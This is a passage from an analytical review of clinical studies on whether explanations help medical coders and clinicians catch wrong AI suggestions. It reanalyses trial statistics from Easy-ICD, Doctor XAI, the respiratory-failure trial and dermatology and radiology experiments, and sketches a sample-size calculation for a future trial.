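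| Notes | Tool | Notes coded | Median time (seconds) | Coded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | No | 90 | 270 | 56 (62%) |
| Long | Yes | 60 | 121.5 | 40 (67%) |
| Short | No | 60 | 101.5 | 36 (60%) |
| Short | Yes | 90 | 119 | 63 (70%) |

On long notes, the tool was associated with coding that was 123 seconds faster (95% interval 81 to 164), or 46% of the 270 seconds that coders needed without it. The gap between the two medians is larger because the researchers' method estimates a typical difference between a note coded with the tool and one coded without it. On short notes, coders were about 11 seconds slower with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

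Accuracy was higher with the tool on both long and short notes, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference ranges from 11 percentage points worse to 20 better on long notes, and from 5 worse to 26 better on short notes. The results are therefore consistent with either a large gain in accuracy or no gain.

It is unclear whether the coders saw an explanation. The trial's protocol, *Improving Quality of ICD-10 Coding Using AI* (Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues, 2024), lists a "color-coded visualization to explain the suggestions" among the parts of the screen. The 2025 paper describes the suggestions but doesn't mention the colours. If the colours were there, everyone who had the suggestions also had the explanation, so the trial can't separate their effects.

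### Does the tool save time only on long notes?

Chomutare and colleagues conclude that Easy-ICD is more useful for long notes than for short ones, but different people had the tool in each half of the trial. Six of the nine people who coded long notes without it were Norwegian, and five of the six who coded them with it were Swedish. Norwegians can usually read Swedish, but probably more slowly than Swedes do. This would have made the tool look better on the long notes and worse on the short ones.

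The same medians could arise if the tool saved everyone 27% of their time on notes of any length and the mostly Norwegian group was 61% slower. On long notes, the mostly Swedish group would then need 167 seconds without the tool and 121.5 with it, and the mostly Norwegian group 270 without it. On short notes, the mostly Swedish group would need 101.5 seconds without the tool, and the mostly Norwegian group 164 without it and 119 with it. These are the times in the table. The trial is reasonable evidence that the tool saves time, but weak evidence that it saves 46% or that the saving depends on length.

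The accuracy results are more consistent. The mostly Norwegian group improved from 62% to 70% when it received the tool, and the mostly Swedish group fell from 67% to 60% when it lost the tool. Both changes suggest that the tool adds about seven percentage points, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

The statistical tests also treated ten notes coded by the same person as independent. A slow coder is slow on most notes, so the 300 notes contain less information than 300 independent notes would, and the published interval for the time saved is too narrow. The protocol had specified up to 30 participants and tests that compare each coder with themselves.

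The software recorded whether coders accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion, and the researchers planned in their protocol to examine how often coders adopted wrong ones. The 2025 paper states that the researchers performed no additional analyses. They published the raw data as an appendix, so if the data include the suggestions, someone else could still count the wrong ones that coders accepted.

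### Eight coders in Taiwan

Chen and colleagues tested their 2021 tool with nine coders and 60 discharge notes from the Far Eastern Memorial Hospital in New Taipei City. The most experienced coder decided which codes were correct. The other eight worked in pairs, and both members of a pair coded the same cases. Each pair first coded ten cases from the medical records alone, then five different cases with the model's predicted codes.

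The median of the coders' F1 scores rose from 0.832 to 0.922. Their median time per case hardly changed, from 5 minutes 39 seconds to 5 minutes 43 seconds. The individual results varied much more:

| Coder | F1 without predictions | F1 with predictions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.801 | 0.893 | +0.092 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.960 | +0.060 |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.951 | −0.029 |
| 4 | 0.867 | 0.950 | +0.083 |
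| 5 | 0.766 | 0.978 | +0.212 |
| 6 | 0.652 | 0.892 | +0.240 |
| 7 | 0.815 | 0.838 | +0.023 |
| 8 | 0.848 | 0.827 | −0.021 |

The two coders with the lowest scores improved the most, and the coder who was almost perfect got slightly worse. This may be partly chance, because someone who does unusually badly on ten cases will probably do better on the next five anyway. Chen and colleagues report that the overall improvement was significant at the 5% level, but an exact version of their test on these eight pairs of scores gives a P value of about 0.055.

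A more serious problem is that everyone worked without the predictions first, so practice or easier cases in the second part could also explain the improvement. The cases in both parts seem to have been fairly easy, since the coders said a normal case takes them 20 to 40 minutes.

The coders probably corrected many of the model's mistakes. The model had an F1 of 0.715 on its own hospital's records, compared with 0.922 for the coders with its help. If it was about as accurate at the new hospital, the coders must have rejected wrong codes, added missed ones, or both. Chen and colleagues don't report how many codes the coders rejected or added. They describe giving the coders predicted codes but don't mention giving them the highlights from the tool's training tab, so the trial probably tested suggestions alone.

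### Nine coders in Jiangsu

Gao and colleagues came closer to testing explanations in their 2024 pilot of CliniCoCo. Nine coders at a hospital in Jiangsu, China, worked on the same ten records. Each coder used only one of three methods: coding by hand, coding with predictions from a "black-box" system, or coding with the full version, which included a heatmap, similar patients and an adjustable threshold. The coders were also divided into seniors, juniors and interns, leaving an average of one person for each combination of experience level and method.

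Coders with either system took about 10 to 12 minutes per record, 30% to 40% less than those who coded by hand, and had higher precision and recall. Coders were most accurate with the full version but slightly slower than with the black-box one, perhaps because they spent time on the extra functions. Senior coders reached an F1 above 0.93 with the full version, compared with 0.72 by hand.

Comparing the full version with the black-box one doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, because Gao and colleagues also removed the strategies that had involved coders in preparing the data and training the model. The two groups may therefore have seen different predictions as well as different screens. With so few coders, the better results could also reflect differences between the coders in each group.

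The interns did worse with the full version than the model did alone. An intern who had accepted all the model's suggestions at a sensible threshold would have done about as well as the model, so these interns must have rejected correct codes or added wrong ones. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the interns' limited knowledge of coding. The seniors and juniors did better than the model.

The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the doctors' lists of diagnoses in the records, making some diagnoses too vague, replacing others with wrong ones and deleting others. Coders using CliniCoCo corrected more of these errors than coders working by hand, especially the deleted diagnoses. This shows that the software can help people correct a doctor's mistakes. The trial did not test whether people correct the software's mistakes, because the researchers did not put errors in its suggestions.

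### No direct test in clinical coding

A direct test would show coders the same predicted codes with and without an explanation and count the wrong ones they accept. A short search in 2026 found no such test for ICD coding, but it was not a systematic review and may have missed one. It consisted of one query of PubMed's open-access articles, two of the preprint server arXiv and one of the web. The queries covered coders' reliance on wrong suggestions, and suggestions with and without explanations. Tests exist for other clinical predictions, such as the online study by Panigutti and Beretta (2022).

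In the closest study, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 medical students and graduates did a related task, labelling terms in MIMIC-III notes with concepts from a vocabulary of more than 400,000. In one part of the study, the software had already labelled many of the terms, and users could accept each label with one click, change it or delete it. About 15% of these labels were wrong. One group also received planted suggestions for text that needed no label, such as the word "sister".

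Users accepted more than 99% of the correct suggestions, but the median user also accepted 17% of the wrong ones. Most people accepted between 10% and 20% of the wrong suggestions, though one accepted 8% and another 58%. Their accuracy in an earlier part of the study didn't predict how many wrong suggestions they accepted. The person who accepted 58% had been more accurate than average, so a hospital can't assume that its best coders will also be the best at reviewing suggestions.

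Levy and colleagues showed one group of users the same suggestions as another, but with a flag on each label indicating high or low confidence. High-confidence labels were right 90% of the time and low-confidence ones 70%, so the flags were informative. They made no noticeable difference to how often users corrected wrong labels, and users said they paid little attention to them. But with only four or five people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The flags also didn't show any evidence from the note, so this result is only indirectly relevant to highlights and quotations.

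Some users didn't look at information that would have exposed an error. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. Ten people accepted it, although the definition was one click away. Users could easily miss an explanation on a separate tab, too.

The suggestions also drew attention away from the rest of the note. Of the terms that the software left unlabelled, the median user with suggestions labelled 58%, compared with 74% for users without them. Yet everyone who received suggestions believed that the suggestions made the remaining terms easier to label. Asking coders whether a tool helps them is therefore a poor way to find out whether they miss more codes. *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models* reports that Portuguese coders were generally satisfied with a prototype, which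 is useful to its developers but doesn't show whether the coders missed more codes when using it.

Agreement between coders can also be misleading. *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders* describes a before-and-after study of a tool that suggests codes for medical forms. Two coders who accept the same suggestion will agree whether it is right or wrong.

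### Why the existing comparisons can't isolate explanations

To measure the effect of explanations, a trial of a coding assistant needs a group that sees only the suggestions. Suppose coders are right on 62% of notes without a tool, 72% with suggestions alone and 70% with suggestions and explanations. The suggestions add ten percentage points and the explanations remove two, but a trial that compared only the complete tool with no tool would show just the net gain of eight.

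As in the earlier example with 100 suggestions, a total can also hide over-reliance. Suppose the tool's suggestion is right for 75 of 100 notes and wrong for 25, and the same coder would get the following numbers right:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right (75 notes) | 50 | 65 |
| Suggestion wrong (25 notes) | 12 | 5 |
| All notes | 62 | 70 |

The coder gets eight more notes right overall, but seven fewer where the suggestion is wrong. The Easy-ICD accuracy figures are totals like those in the last row, so they could reflect either this pattern or one in which the tool did no harm.

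### What a trial needs to record

A panel of coders first has to decide from the full record which codes are right, including any that the hospital did not assign, and which alternatives are acceptable. Four measurements then show how well the review worked:

| Measurement | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right suggestions | Right suggestions accepted ÷ right suggestions shown | Whether coders reject good codes |
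| Acceptance of wrong suggestions | Wrong suggestions accepted ÷ wrong suggestions shown | Over-reliance |
| Missed codes added | Supported codes that the coder adds ÷ supported codes that the tool missed | Whether coders still read the rest of the record |
| Time | Minutes per record, including time spent on explanations | Whether faster work comes with more errors |

The first two should remain separate, because Beckh and colleagues warn that explanations can lead to too much trust in the software or an aversion to it. The trial should also record the final code, because a coder who replaces a wrong suggestion with another wrong code has noticed the error but not corrected it.

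In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), some physicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing the software's. The paper reports how many wrong diagnoses they then corrected and how many right ones they changed to wrong ones. A trial with coders could measure the same things, but the coders would have to code every record before seeing the suggestions. That takes longer and may make them more critical than they would be in normal work.

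### A trial that could answer the question

The trial would compare coders who see suggestions alone with coders who see the same suggestions and an explanation. Everyone would have the full record and the same search tools. The wrong suggestions should be a real model's mistakes, because an invented error may be much easier to spot than a real one, such as a pneumonia code suggested because the record mentions "suspected pneumonia". If far more suggestions were wrong than usual, coders might become unusually suspicious.

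If a trial switches the explanations on and off at random from one record to the next, coders who learn from them that the model overlooks negation will still remember this when the explanations are off. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that such learning biases trials that randomise assistance case by case. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed took account of how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They recommend giving some people the assistance throughout and others none, with further groups that start or stop using it at different times.

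A simpler version would suit a first trial of explanations. All coders would first code 25 records without explanations. The researchers would then randomly choose half of the coders to receive explanations for the next 25 records, while the rest continued without them. The researchers could use the first 25 records to measure how readily each coder accepts wrong suggestions. No coder would lose the explanations after receiving them, so anything learned from them could not affect the records coded without them.

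The main result would be the share of wrong suggestions that coders accept. Ignoring the first 25 records for the moment, the number of coders needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × 7.84 × (s² + p(1 − p)/m) / d²

Here s is the standard deviation between coders, p is the average share of wrong suggestions they accept, m is the number of wrong suggestions each coder sees, and d is the difference the trial should detect. The number 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

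Levy and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.14 between users. Suppose explanations reduce acceptance of wrong suggestions from 20% to 10%, so that p is 0.15 on average and d is 0.10. If each record has eight right suggestions and two wrong ones, 25 records contain 50 wrong suggestions, and the formula gives

n = 15.68 × (0.0196 + 0.00255) / 0.01 ≈ 35

The trial would therefore need 70 coders. Keeping s and p the same, the requirement changes as follows:

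| Wrong suggestions per coder | Coders per group for a 10-point difference | Coders per group for a 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 203 |
| 50 | 35 | 139 |
| 200 | 32 | 127 |

Once each coder has reviewed about 50 wrong suggestions, giving them more records hardly reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from differences between coders. With 15 coders, as in the Easy-ICD trial, this design could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more.

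Adjusting for how often each coder accepts wrong suggestions in the first 25 records would allow a smaller trial. If that rate has a correlation of 0.7 with the coder's rate in the second half, the trial would need about 18 coders per group instead of 35. Levy and colleagues found a correlation of that size between users' acceptance of two kinds of wrong suggestion, but only a handful of people had received both kinds, so a pilot would have to check the correlation.

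At ten minutes per record, each coder would work for a little over eight hours, about as long as Levy and colleagues' participants did. Recruitment would be harder, because if coders responded as rarely as they did to Easy-ICD, finding 36 would take at least 240 invitations. A professional association could help. *An online experiment to assess bias in professional medical coding* recruited members of a national coding organisation in the United States and randomly assigned clinical scenarios to them.

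The researchers should also decide in advance how many correct codes they would accept losing. If each record has eight correct suggestions and two wrong ones, a fall of ten percentage points in acceptance of wrong suggestions prevents one error per five records. A fall of only 2.5 points in acceptance of correct suggestions would lose as many correct codes.

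## Experiments that give clinicians explained predictions

In more direct tests from other branches of medicine, clinicians use software that forecasts an illness, suggests a diagnosis or recommends a treatment. Of these tasks, forecasting a patient's future diagnosis codes is the most similar to coding, and the Doctor XAI method explains such forecasts.

### How Doctor XAI explains a forecast

In *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues apply the explanation method Doctor XAI to Doctor AI, a recurrent network that they trained on MIMIC-IV patients with at least two admissions. The network reads the ICD-9 codes from a patient's past admissions and ranks 273 groups of diagnoses by how likely they are at the next one. Its top 30 groups included 70% of those that appeared. Doctor XAI builds a small decision tree that imitates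 the network for patients similar to the one in question, without using the network's internal workings.

It begins by finding those similar patients through the code hierarchy. For two codes c₁ and c₂, let L be the lowest category that contains both, R the top of the hierarchy, and d the number of steps between two points. Then

similarity = 2d(L, R) / (d(c₁, L) + d(c₂, L) + 2d(L, R))

The codes 276.1 (diluted blood, usually from low sodium) and 276.2 (acidosis) share category 276, which is three steps below the top of the code hierarchy, so their similarity is 6/(1 + 1 + 6), or 0.75. Acidosis and a disease of the oesophagus share no category below the top, so their similarity is 0. The software scores the difference between two visits by counting the changes needed to turn one list of codes into the other. Replacing a code adds 1 minus the similarity of the two codes to the score, and inserting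 or deleting a code adds 1. The software then aligns the two patients' sequences of visits and totals the differences.

Next, the software alters the histories of the most similar patients. In each history, it picks a code at random, such as 276.4, and removes every code in category 276. A history with seven different codes in three categories allows 128 combinations if codes are removed individually, but only eight if whole categories are removed. Doctor AI then makes a forecast for each altered history. The software doesn't alter the patient's own history because every version might get the same forecast, and a tree can't learn from examples that all have the same answer.

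The tree needs one number per code, so the software adds up a score for each visit in which the code appears: 0.5 for the last visit, 0.25 for the one before, 0.125 for the one before that, and so on. A code from both of the last two visits scores 0.75. The tree learns to reproduce Doctor AI's forecasts from these numbers.

Finally, the patient's path through the tree becomes a rule. For one patient with a forecast of acute myocardial infarction (a heart attack), the rule was:

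| Earlier code | Patient's score | Condition in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Past procedure to widen a coronary artery | 0.75 | More than 0.3125 |
| Narrowed coronary arteries | 0.75 | More than 0.375 |
| Nerve damage from diabetes | 0 | At most 0.34375 |

The software turns this rule into a sentence stating that the patient had each of the first two codes at least once in the last two visits and did not have the third in the last visit. The sentence is looser than the rule, because a patient whose coronary artery code appears only in the second-to-last visit would fit the sentence but score 0.25, which fails the condition in the tree.

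The clinician reads a simplified account of a decision tree that approximates the neural network. Panigutti and colleagues tested how well the tree's predictions matched the network's for 1,000 patients with heart conditions, using altered histories that the tree had not learned from. With ten similar patients, the average micro-F1 was 0.90, and it fell to 0.80 when the method did not use the code hierarchy. The match is close, but the test did not cover the sentence the clinician reads.

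### The user study of Doctor XAI

The first interface showed the patient's history as a chart, with visits from left to right and a row for each diagnosis. Grey dots marked codes that did not affect the forecast, and blue dots marked codes that did. Yellow dots marked absent conditions that would have changed the forecast. The sentence appeared beside the chart, and pointing at a phrase highlighted the matching dots.

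Panigutti and colleagues tested this interface online with 45 health workers and analysed the results of 41: 26 nurses, 11 doctors and four others. Each assessed two patients in random order, one with the forecast alone and one with the forecast and its explanation. For each patient, they read the history, estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, saw the software's forecast, and gave a second estimate.

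The main measure was the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves after seeing it. If I is the first estimate, F the final one and A the advice,

weight of advice = |F − I| / |A − I|

The advice counted as 100% for both patients because the researchers used only patients whose heart attack the model had correctly forecast. They excluded three people whose initial estimate was 100%, since the formula would have divided by zero. The median weight of advice was 0.12 with the forecast alone and 0.33 with the explanation, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. At these medians, someone who started at 40% would move to about 47% with the forecast alone and 60% with the explanation.

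The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a person who moves away from the advice, from 40% to 20%, also scores 0.33. Some of that movement could be a reaction against the explanation.

The explanation affected how participants changed their estimates, but it did not significantly affect their ratings of the system's reliability, predictability and efficiency, their confidence in their answers, or their intention to use the software. Panigutti and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have influenced participants without their noticing.

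Almost everyone preferred the version with an explanation, but many found it hard to use. They complained of too much information and confusing ICD-9 codes, and one called the decision process "lengthy and arduous". Others said it left out facts they would normally consider, such as the patient's age, test results and the time between visits. Several wanted to know how often the forecasts were right, which the interface did not show.

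In response, the researchers redesigned the interface to show the explanation in stages. A doctor first sees each patient's risk, then can ask for the sentence, the relevant diagnoses and finally the full history. Ten members of the research team judged this version easier to use, but it still doesn't show how reliable the forecasts are, because the underlying model didn't provide that information.

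### SHAP scores with a clinical interpretation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), in npj Digital Medicine, reports a larger change in advice-taking. Its 63 participants were surgeons and physicians with experience ordering blood products before operations. They made decisions about short patient cases before and after seeing the software's advice. They saw only the result in one condition, the result with SHAP scores for the patient's characteristics in another, and the result with both the scores and a clinical interpretation in the third. Each condition had six cases, and the researchers varied the order.

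| Average score | Result alone | With SHAP scores | With SHAP scores and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trust | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The first three rows combine the separate averages for senior doctors, fellows and residents. Stated trust and advice-taking both rose in this study, unlike in the Doctor XAI study. The interpretation seems to have given clinicians the explanation in clinical language that users of Doctor XAI had asked for.

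Senior doctors changed the most. Their weight of advice rose from 0.34 to 0.73 with the interpretation, the same level the residents reached. In the surgical departments it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could be due to chance. The change among senior doctors could be good or bad, depending on how good the advice was.

### Why more advice-taking is not better calibration

To measure trust calibration, a study has to include both right and wrong advice and report the results separately. In this invented example, two explanations raise the weight of right advice equally:

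| | Weight of right advice | Weight of wrong advice | Average if 80% of advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Explanation A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Explanation B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Explanation B is much better for a reviewer, but it would score the same as A in a study that gave only correct advice and lower than A in one that pooled correct and incorrect advice.

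The Doctor XAI study included only correct forecasts, so Panigutti and colleagues say it cannot show what effect the explanations have when the software is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation. Advice with explanations made clinicians more accurate, but all the advice was correct, so anything that made them follow it more would have improved their accuracy.

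Researchers can also vary the explanation while keeping the advice the same, as in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. For ten cases in that study, researchers randomly shuffled the patient characteristics and their contributions, had experts confirm that the resulting explanations made no medical sense, and gave them to clinicians without a warning. If clinicians follow a dose as readily with a scrambled explanation as with a real one, they are persuaded by the presence of an explanation, regardless of its content.

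### Accurate and biased models for respiratory failure

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested both good and bad advice in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read cases of acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause.

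Each participant first diagnosed two patients without software, and their accuracy on these was 73.0%. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions. For three of these the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three from a model with a deliberate, systematic bias. The researchers randomly assigned 226 people to see image-based explanations as well, while 231 saw the predictions alone. The changes from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were:

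| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard model helped it. Explanations recovered about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased model, but that difference could easily be due to chance (the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). The trial therefore rules out explanations fully offsetting the harm, though they may offset a useful part of it. There was no sign that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept bad predictions.

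Jabbour offered a reason in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it shows about the model. A highlighted area of lung shows where the model found its evidence, but the clinician must still decide whether that is a sensible place to look, and then whether the shadow there is pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart.

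### Written reasons for skin diagnoses

Language models can explain a prediction in words, which may be easier to understand than a highlighted image and also more persuasive. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared written explanations, highlighted images, displays of similar images, and a display of only the prediction and its confidence. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the explanations. It had to justify a separate skin model's prediction, much as a language model might justify a code it has been given.

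In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 images, and the skin model was right about ten of them. The software changed their accuracy as follows:

| Display | Change when the model was right (points) | Change when the model was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
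| Highlighted image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reason | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped more when the model was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written reasons still gave the best overall result, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction, because the model was right five times out of six. Based on the table, written reasons would beat the bare prediction whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time. As in the earlier example with 100 suggestions, a total can hide that people got worse at rejecting errors, though here the total improved.

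GPT-4V rarely invented anything in its written reasons. When the skin model mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a recognised sign of melanoma, but unusual moles can be asymmetrical too. The text's persuasiveness also didn't depend on its quality. When the predictions were correct, the advantage of written reasons over highlighted and similar images was most noticeable among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

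In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the skin disease themselves. Wrong predictions did not mislead them in the same way, and Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), which covers the version published in Nature Medicine that August, reports that accuracy rose 17.7 points with written reasons and 25.8 points with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the physicians' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right when they had the written reasons, which could help a reviewer decide what to check again.

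The physicians' resilience is hard to compare with the public's. Without software, physicians named the correct disease as their first choice only 11.5% of the time, because the task was open-ended and the images were difficult, so they had few correct answers to lose when the model was wrong. The public started at about 70%, so bad advice could lower their accuracy much more. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also describes the effect as fading sharply, but not completely, with clinical training.

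In both groups, people who saw the software's suggestion before giving their own answer did worse when the suggestion was wrong. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* mentions a possible remedy, which is to have users commit to a hypothesis before they see the software's. For coders, this would mean reading at least part of the record first.

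### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports the most favourable recent result for written explanations. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

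| Form of advice | Average length (words) | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 63 | 75% | 5.0 |
| Five possible diagnoses | 209 | 65% for the first, 80% for the list | 2.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 189 | 80% | 12.2 |

Only the last gain was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning also beat the brief diagnosis by 7.2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Text length can't explain this, since the list of five diagnoses was longer and helped least.

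Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the software's errors. However, the groups also received different advice. The prompt that asked for reasoning produced 16 correct diagnoses out of 20, compared with 15 for the brief one. Radiologists who accepted every diagnosis would therefore have scored five percentage points higher with the reasoning prompt, even if they never read the reasoning. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the reasoning group's advantage over the brief-diagnosis group was no longer significant at the 5% level. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, a study would have to attach it to identical diagnoses, as Xu and colleagues did.

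### Do clinicians use the explanations?

Clinicians may get most of the benefit from a model's prediction, with little added by an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with a model's prediction. When the software also marked the parts of the image that had influenced the model, accuracy was 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

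In another of the eight studies, explanations that showed how an image would have to change to get a different prediction improved people's understanding, trust and satisfaction more than two other kinds of explanation did. The 118 participants were not medical experts, and none of these three measures shows whether they caught more errors.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulated treatment decisions. Unsafe recommendations attracted significantly more attention than safe ones, so the physicians seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But they didn't look appreciably more at any of the four kinds of explanation when the recommendation was unsafe. Their reports of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. These results are a reason not to assume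 that a suspicious coder will look at the highlights. The coder may go straight to the record, which could be the better choice.

### Rejecting right advice

Clinicians can rely too little on software as well as too much. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collected decisions from seven clinical tasks in which experts gave their own diagnosis, saw a real or simulated system's answer, and then made a final decision. The data don't compare advice with and without explanations, but they show what clinicians do when they disagree with software. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

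| Task | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Gave up a wrong answer for right advice | Final accuracy | Accuracy of the better party alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 91% | 16% | 77% | 80% (software) |
| Heart traces | 86% | 41% | 66% | 70% (software) |
| Spine X-rays | 90% | 81% | 88% | 79% (clinicians) |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 85% | 37% | 78% | 83% (software) |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 85% | 34% | 80% | 81% (software) |
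| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 78% | 34% | 84% | 83% (clinicians) |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 64% | 77% | 80% | 77% (clinicians) |

In four tasks, clinicians with software were less accurate than the software alone because they often kept their own wrong answers. They accepted a valid correction in at most 41% of cases, while they kept their right answers against wrong advice at least 84% of the time. For the knee scans, they rejected right advice 238 times and gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 21 times. Campagner and colleagues call the lower accuracy a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong system discourages people from correcting it, but these counts don't support that explanation.

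All of these clinicians gave their own answers before they saw the advice. That order may protect against over-reliance, as the skin experiment suggests, but it also seems to make people reluctant to change their answers. An explanation that led clinicians to give the advice more weight could have improved their decisions on the knee scans but worsened them on the colorectal lesions, where they already abandoned 36% of their right answers when the software was wrong.

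Campagner and colleagues warn that explanations can increase deference because they are persuasive. They recommend using explanations to show how reliable an individual prediction is, or to offer alternative hypotheses. In coding, a system could mark the kinds of suggestions that coders often reject, or show a second code that fits the same passage.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

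These mixed results make more sense if an explanation's value depends on what it costs to check a suggestion. A reviewer with hundreds of decisions to make can't verify everything. Let q be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, s the share of errors that a check would reveal, v the value of catching an error, measured in seconds of work, and c the time the check takes. A check is worthwhile if

q × s × v > c

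Suppose that 20% of suggested codes are wrong and that catching an error is worth 300 seconds. Reading the relevant parts of a long record takes 90 seconds and reveals 90% of errors. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.9 × 300, or 54 seconds, which is less than the time the check takes, so a busy coder accepts the code without checking. If the software links to a quotation, reading it takes 10 seconds and reveals half of the errors. The expected benefit is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 300, or 30 seconds, so the coder reads the quotation and catches half of the errors instead of none.

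This is the best case for explanations, but the same arithmetic can work against them. If the record is short and takes only 40 seconds, a coder without explanations has good reason to read it:

| Check | Time (seconds) | Errors revealed | Benefit minus time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a long record | 90 | 90% | −36 |
| Reading a short record | 40 | 90% | 14 |
| Reading only the quotation | 10 | 50% | 20 |

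When a quotation is available, the coder does better by reading only the quotation, and the share of errors caught falls from 90% to 50%. The share falls because a quick check has replaced a thorough one, not because the coder is careless or gullible. Explanations should therefore help most where coders would otherwise check nothing, and may do harm where coders now read carefully.

A persuasive explanation can also change the coder's estimate of q. In this example, the quotation is worth reading if the coder believes more than about 7% of suggestions are wrong. If fluent reasons convince the coder that the figure is 5%, even a ten-second check will not seem worth the time.

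The experiments offer some support for this account. Highlights on scans produced little or no benefit, and they do little to make checking easier because the clinician already has the image and still has to interpret it. The radiologists who did best received step-by-step reasoning, which gives them separate claims to compare with the case. Neither result tests the account, since neither shows how long it took to verify a prediction.

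Other results count against it. Users of Doctor XAI complained that the explanation slowed their decisions, yet they followed the forecast more. An easy check also helps only if the reviewer has some reason to make it. The physicians in the eye-tracking study did not look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe, and in the study by Levy and colleagues, ten people accepted a wrong label whose definition was one click away.

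### How far the results apply to coding

Coding has an advantage over most of these tasks because the answer is usually in the record. In the invented discharge note, a coder can confirm N39.0 in a few seconds by reading the line "Urine culture confirmed urinary tract infection." A clinician given Doctor XAI's sentence can confirm the earlier codes but not the forecast. The failure of image explanations to correct a biased model is therefore weak evidence about whether linked quotations help coders catch errors.

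The advantage disappears for some wrong codes. Douglas and colleagues found that the highlighted terms often fully match the description of a code judged wrong. To reject such a code, a coder needs a coding rule or a sentence elsewhere in the record. The highlight is accurate but supports the wrong conclusion, like GPT-4V's remark about the asymmetrical mole. The skin experiment with the public is a better guide to these cases than the urine culture example, especially for a coder new to the specialty.

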